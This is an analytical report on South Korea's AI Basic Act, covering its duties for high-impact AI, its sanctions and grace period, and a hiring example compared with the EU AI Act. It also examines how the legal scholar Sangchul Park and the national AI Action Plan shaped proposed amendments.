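Operators must "endeavour" to assess how a high-impact product will affect people's fundamental rights before they provide it. The assessment should consider people who are especially vulnerable to AI's effects. Operators face no penalty for failing to do an assessment, but they have an incentive to do one because public bodies must give priority to assessed products. The ministry's guideline on impact assessment contains a form for companies to fill in and a worked example.

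The ministry gives this task to suppliers, while the EU AI Act gives it to deployers. A deployer is usually better placed to do it. A hospital, for example, knows who its patients are and how staff use the system's output, while the supplier may have to guess. A separate Korean law will require public bodies that use AI to carry out impact assessments from 28 February 2027.

### Representatives of foreign companies (Article 36)

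A foreign operator with no address or office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (US$662 million) in the previous year.
- It had revenue of at least 10 billion won (US$6.6 million) from AI services in the previous year.
- It had an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.
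- The ministry has fined it for disobeying an order under the Act.

The dollar figures come from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US government's guide for exporters. The representative submits the safety results required by Article 32, asks the ministry to confirm whether a product is high-impact, and helps the company carry out its Article 34 duties.

### Sanctions and the grace period

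According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the Science Minister can investigate operators and order them to correct a breach or suspend a service. Operators can be fined up to 30 million won (about US$20,000) for failing to tell users in advance about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, or disobeying an order. According to Shin & Kim, an operator that breaks the labelling rules or the high-impact duties first receives a corrective order, and risks a fine only if it ignores that order.

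These fines are small for large companies. A foreign company with revenue of 1 trillion won must appoint a representative, but the maximum fine for not doing so is 0.003 percent of that revenue. The Privacy Commission's 2026 fine on the retailer Coupang, under data protection law, was more than 20,000 times the AI Basic Act's maximum. An order to suspend a popular service could cost a company far more than the fine.

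The duties have applied since 22 January 2026, but the ministry announced a grace period for investigations and fines that runs until at least January 2027. During this period the ministry investigates only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. It also runs a help desk through an industry association to answer companies' questions about the Act.

### An example from hiring

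Park uses a hiring example to show how the Act differs from its European counterpart. Company A develops hiring software, company B resells it, company C uses it to recruit staff, and D applies for a job at C. Suppose the software rejects applicants without any human decision, since otherwise it would not be high-impact under the ministry's guideline.

| | Under the Science Ministry's reading | Under the EU AI Act |
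|---|---|---|
| A, which develops the software | Developer and supplier, with high-impact duties | Provider, with high-risk duties |
| B, which resells it | Supplier, with high-impact duties, though it can rely on much of A's work | Distributor, with lighter duties |
| C, which hires staff with it | User, with protection and no duties | Deployer, with high-risk duties |
| D, who applies for the job | Affected person, with no protection except through an impact assessment | Affected person, with protection |

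Under the EU AI Act, A must design the software so that people can oversee it, and C must oversee it and monitor how it works. C must also tell D that it is using the software to help make the decision. B mainly has to check that the product carries the EU's conformity mark, avoid selling software that breaks the rules, and report problems. These are the rules as adopted in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties by up to 16 months. Unlike the Korean Act, the EU AI Act also bans some uses of AI outright.

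When an employer in Korea uses an AI hiring tool, the AI Basic Act requires the tool's developer and supplier to make sure the employer knows it runs on AI, but nobody has to tell job applicants. The developer and supplier must also plan for human oversight, although neither of them deals with applicants or decides whom to hire. The employer does both but has no duties under the Act. The AI Strategy Committee has since told the ministry to change the Act to protect affected persons, such as these applicants.

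The ministry's guidance is less consistent than the table suggests. Its guideline on high-impact AI excludes companies that only use AI internally, which would exclude C. But a question in its guideline on operators' duties concerns a company that buys a system and "simply operates" it. The ministry answers that suppliers need a risk management plan too, though they can adopt the developer's. This could mean that C has duties, or the ministry may have been thinking of a company that runs the system as a service for customers. The same guideline recommends, but does not require, that operators consider affected persons when the user is someone else.

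D can still ask C for an explanation or review under the Personal Information Protection Act. But if a manager at C made the final decision, that right would not apply, and under the ministry's interpretation, the high-impact duties would not apply either.

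## How did the university's legal scholars influence the AI Basic Act?

Sangchul Park, the law professor and critic of the Act, had the best-documented influence, most of which came after the Act passed. Park advised the Science Ministry in 2021 not to copy the European Union's approach, but the ministry adopted much of it. Park later chaired a group whose draft, by Park's account, became the model for a government plan to amend the Act. SAPI has no documented role in either episode.

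Much of this history comes from Park's 2026 article, which draws partly on personal experience. Park belongs to the Global Cooperation Division of the AI Strategy Committee, though the article gives Park's own views, not the committee's. Park therefore knows the process firsthand but may overrate their own part in it. The Science Ministry funded the research, which if anything makes the article's harsh criticism of the ministry more credible.

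Park's CV lists an affiliation with the Center for Trustworthy AI, SAPI's closest partner, but none with SAPI. Park has written papers with Haksoo Ko on de-identifying personal data and on Covid-19 contact tracing, and one with Yong Lim on technology in the pandemic. Being their colleague is not enough to attribute Park's work on the Act to SAPI.

### How the Act passed

The National AI Strategy of December 2019 promised a basic law on AI and a policy of allowing first and regulating later. The ministry gave the drafting to the National Information Society Agency and set up an expert task force to support it. The task force's four rounds began in April 2020, March 2021, June 2022 and August 2023.

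Park describes the members as mainly lawyers from law firms, scholars and other specialists, but names none of them. No available source shows that a SAPI member served on the task forces or took part in the National Assembly's hearings on the Act. Some may have done so, since full membership lists are missing. The legal task force that Ko chaired belonged to a presidential committee, not the ministry.

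Although the Act originated in legislators' bills, the ministry also influenced it. The ministry's agency produced a draft before legislators introduced 11 bills in the 2020–2024 Assembly. According to Park, Korean ministries often go through legislators because legislators' bills don't need the public notice and regulatory impact assessment that government bills do.

An Assembly subcommittee approved the consolidated bill on 14 February 2023. Civil society groups objected to its "allow first, regulate later" principle, and in August the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, recommended replacing the principle with a human rights impact assessment. The bill lapsed in May 2024.

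Of the 19 bills in the next Assembly, Shin & Kim count five from the ruling party, 12 from the opposition and two introduced jointly, so support for some kind of AI law was broad. The Assembly dropped the disputed principle, and the science committee merged the bills on 26 November 2024. "High-risk AI" became "high-impact AI", a term from a Canadian bill that never passed.

On 17 December the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee argued for passing the bill first and fixing any gaps by amendment. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December. Park thinks haste and a lack of expertise led to errors, such as two labelling provisions that largely overlap. The science committee also oversees broadcasting, a fiercely partisan subject in Korea. Of its 20 members, 11 were former journalists and only three had a background in science or technology.

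### Why the ministry went the other way

The ministry's leaders asked for expert advice in 2021, just after the European Commission proposed its AI Act. Park recalls objecting that the European model was based on precaution rather than evidence of risk, and that a single set of duties for all sectors would fit many of them badly. For example, a hiring tool mainly needs to be fair, while a system that controls a power station mainly needs to be safe. A general law might apply fairness and safety rules to both, on top of the laws that already govern each sector.

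Park's footnote is the only evidence for this exchange, but Park had already argued against the European model in a newspaper column in December 2023, a year before the Act passed. But the final Act has much lighter sanctions than the European one, and its rules for the largest systems drew partly on a Californian bill.

Park argues that the ministry made this choice mainly because it wanted more power. The part of the ministry that handles AI grew out of the old communications ministry, which regulated telephone companies and gradually extended its authority to internet services and platforms. A law covering AI in every sector would continue that expansion and help the ministry compete with other agencies for control of a new field.

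This is an inference from the ministry's history, and Park also gives other explanations. Ministers wanted a law quickly, partly because the Korean public tends to blame the government after an accident if there was no law against it. Officials also implied to Park that they mainly wanted a legal basis for supporting industry, and that they included regulation to win over civil society groups and progressive legislators. The ministry later narrowed the definition of high-impact AI and suspended most investigations for a year, which fits this second explanation better, because an agency that only wanted more control would have had little reason to do either.

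Civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, wanted a law on the European model, with bans on some uses of AI. They didn't get the bans, but their opposition and that of the Human Rights Commission helped to stop the 2023 bill and remove the principle they disliked.

NAVER and Kakao welcomed the Act's support measures but worried about the duties it imposed. Park thinks the government was more lenient than the EU partly because Korea has strong domestic internet companies to protect. American companies lobbied through the Business Software Alliance, which asked in August 2021 for clearer definitions of "user" and "AI business operator". Park writes that the government considered these companies' views carefully because of the alliance with the United States and the risk of a trade dispute. Given these other influences,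 one professor's advice is unlikely to have been decisive.

### Did the guidelines change whom the Act protects?

After the Act passed, the ministry had about a year to write the detailed rules and recruited some 80 experts to help. In April 2025 the legislator Jeonga Hwang proposed a bill to delay enforcement by three years, but it failed in committee. According to Bae, Kim & Lee (2025), a Korean law firm, the ministry released the draft Enforcement Decree on 8 September 2025 and drafts of five guidelines nine days later.

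Park's main argument is that these rules changed the nature of the law. Park thinks the law was meant to protect affected persons from companies that develop or use AI. In the hiring example, the developer now owes its duties to the employer, not the applicant. Park compares this to telecoms regulation, which protects customers from a powerful network operator. But a small software company has no such power over a large employer, and the two can settle their responsibilities in a contract.

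The argument is only partly right about the guidelines, because the Assembly had already written "user" into the duties on notice and protection. Park acknowledges this and calls it a legislative mistake. The ministry therefore did not remove a protection that the Act had clearly given to affected persons.

The ministry did change who has to provide the protection. Park thinks "AI use business operator", the Act's term for suppliers, was meant to cover deployers such as the employer. The definition refers to those who provide products or services "by use of" a developer's AI, and the European law that served as a model puts duties on deployers. The ministry put more weight on the word "provide". Its reading also has support in the text, since an employer that screens applicants does not obviously provide them with an AI product or service.

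If the courts preferred Park's reading, the employer would have to manage risks and arrange human oversight, which would help applicants because the employer makes the decision. But the employer would still owe notice only to "users", and an applicant does not clearly fit that definition. Reversing the guidelines would therefore not fully protect applicants, and the Assembly would have to change the Act to do so.

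The labelling rules are a partial exception to Park's argument. Park accepts that the stricter marking of content that leaves a service is mainly for people who see it later, not for the user who created it.

### Too much regulation or too little?

Some critics think the Act regulates too much. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report for the American think tank ITIF, Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar (2025) praise the Act's measures on data, skills and AI clusters as a possible model for other countries, but argue that its regulations could undermine these strengths. They think the Act defines AI too broadly, and that its computing threshold, labelling rules and high-impact category create paperwork without making companies more accountable.

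Korean companies had similar worries. The Center for Free Enterprise (2025) reported that they feared the vague definition of high-impact AI would cover too many products, although they welcomed a clearer legal basis and more state support. Park added that start-ups were poorly prepared to comply.

Civil society groups think the Act regulates too little. The day after it took effect, four of them issued a statement whose title accused it of turning "a blind eye to citizens' safety and human rights". The Human Rights Commission had opposed any delay in enforcement and asked for changes to the draft decree in December 2025. The *Korea CSO Joint Statement* urged the government to accept the Commission's recommendations.

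The ministry replies to the first group of critics that the Act focuses on promoting industry and keeps to the "minimum necessary regulation". 양승엽, in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), also reads the Act as mixing European and American approaches while leaning towards promotion. The ministry's reply is less convincing as an answer to civil society, since it amounts to agreeing that the Act does little.

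The two criticisms can both be true because they concern different people. Under the ministry's reading, the Act burdens software companies that have no contact with job applicants and does almost nothing for the applicants.

### The draft behind Item 34

The Korean Association for AI and Law, which Ko once led, set up a committee to propose amendments to the Act. Park, a director of the Association, chaired the committee's second subcommittee. The members struggled to agree. Park calls the overall outcome vague but writes that the subcommittee's draft became the "prototype" for Item 34 of the national AI Action Plan.

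The AI Strategy Committee and the Science Ministry published the final plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, in February 2026. It has 99 tasks. Item 34, on AI legislation, criticises the Act's regulatory provisions and draft rules for a lack of clarity, fairness, practicality and consistency with other countries. The Committee had considered delaying the Act but settled for listing what should change after it took effect, partly because a delay would have needed the Assembly's cooperation.

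Item 34 recommends four changes to the Act itself:

- replace "user" with "affected person" as the person to be protected
- divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers
- clarify how far developers are responsible for what others do with their AI
- improve the transparency rules

It also recommends changes to the decree and guidelines, such as stating that general-purpose models are not high-impact AI. In the longer run, ministries would update the laws for their own sectors, and the Science Ministry would then remove overlapping duties under the AI Basic Act.

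All this is close to what Park had argued for. The plan calls for a "context-specific" system of regulation, which is Park's term for the alternative to a general AI law. Park also had direct access to the process through the Global Cooperation Division. According to Park, its chair, the computer scientist Alice Oh, played a significant part in shaping Item 34.

The evidence that the Association's draft was the source is weaker. Item 34 and its notes do not mention the Association. The AI Strategy Committee had a draft of the whole plan by November 2025, while the Association's published proposal dates from December. Park's subcommittee may have finished its part earlier, but the dates alone don't show which text came first.

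Other groups had asked for some of the same changes. CCIA, an American technology industry association, wanted the decree to separate the duties of developers and deployers (CCIA 2025). BSA had made a similar request in October 2025 and repeated its earlier recommendations in comments to the ministry that December (BSA 2025). Civil society groups had called for the protection of citizens affected by AI. Unlike Park, CCIA wanted "user" to mean the final recipient of a product or service, which would exclude businesses that build AI into their own services but would not clearly include a job applicant.

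Park therefore likely influenced Item 34, given the similar content and Park's position. The claim that the Association's draft was the main source relies on Park's word.

### Where the amendment stands

Park writes that the AI Strategy Committee "mandated" the changes, but the plan calls them policy recommendations that may be further adjusted after consultation. The ministry was to set up a body to prepare the amendment by the middle of 2026 and then consult the Assembly, but Item 34 gives no deadline for a bill. By contrast, the plan calls for a bill allowing AI developers to train on copyrighted works, possibly as an amendment to the same Act, to reach the Assembly by the end of 2026.

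The AI Strategy Committee has some power to press the ministry. Since September 2025, it has been able to coordinate ministries' AI policies and check whether the ministries carry them out, according to Shin & Kim. The ministry has formed a task force on the amendment, but Park is unsure how much of Item 34 it will keep in its bill.

Ten days before the Act took effect, Financial News (2026) reported that more people outside the government were also pressing for a public debate on amending it to begin at once. But the amendment of December 2025 and the decree changes that followed it dealt instead with support measures and, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved as President Lee steps up AI drive*, a reorganisation of the presidential committee. No bill to make the Item 34 changes appears in the available records up to late 2026.

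Even if the Assembly adopts these proposals, protecting "affected persons" would not necessarily mean stricter regulation, and civil society groups want much more than the proposals include. Park would make deployers tell affected persons that they use AI, but would remove from the Act most duties that apply while a system is in use, such as real-time human oversight, and leave them to sector laws. Impact assessments could at first be limited to public bodies. A job applicant would then learn that a private employer used AI, but the employer would not have to assess its effect on applicants' rights.

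The ministry's grace period may end as early as January 2027. If no amendment has passed by then, the ministry could start fining companies under provisions that, according to its own action plan, need correcting.
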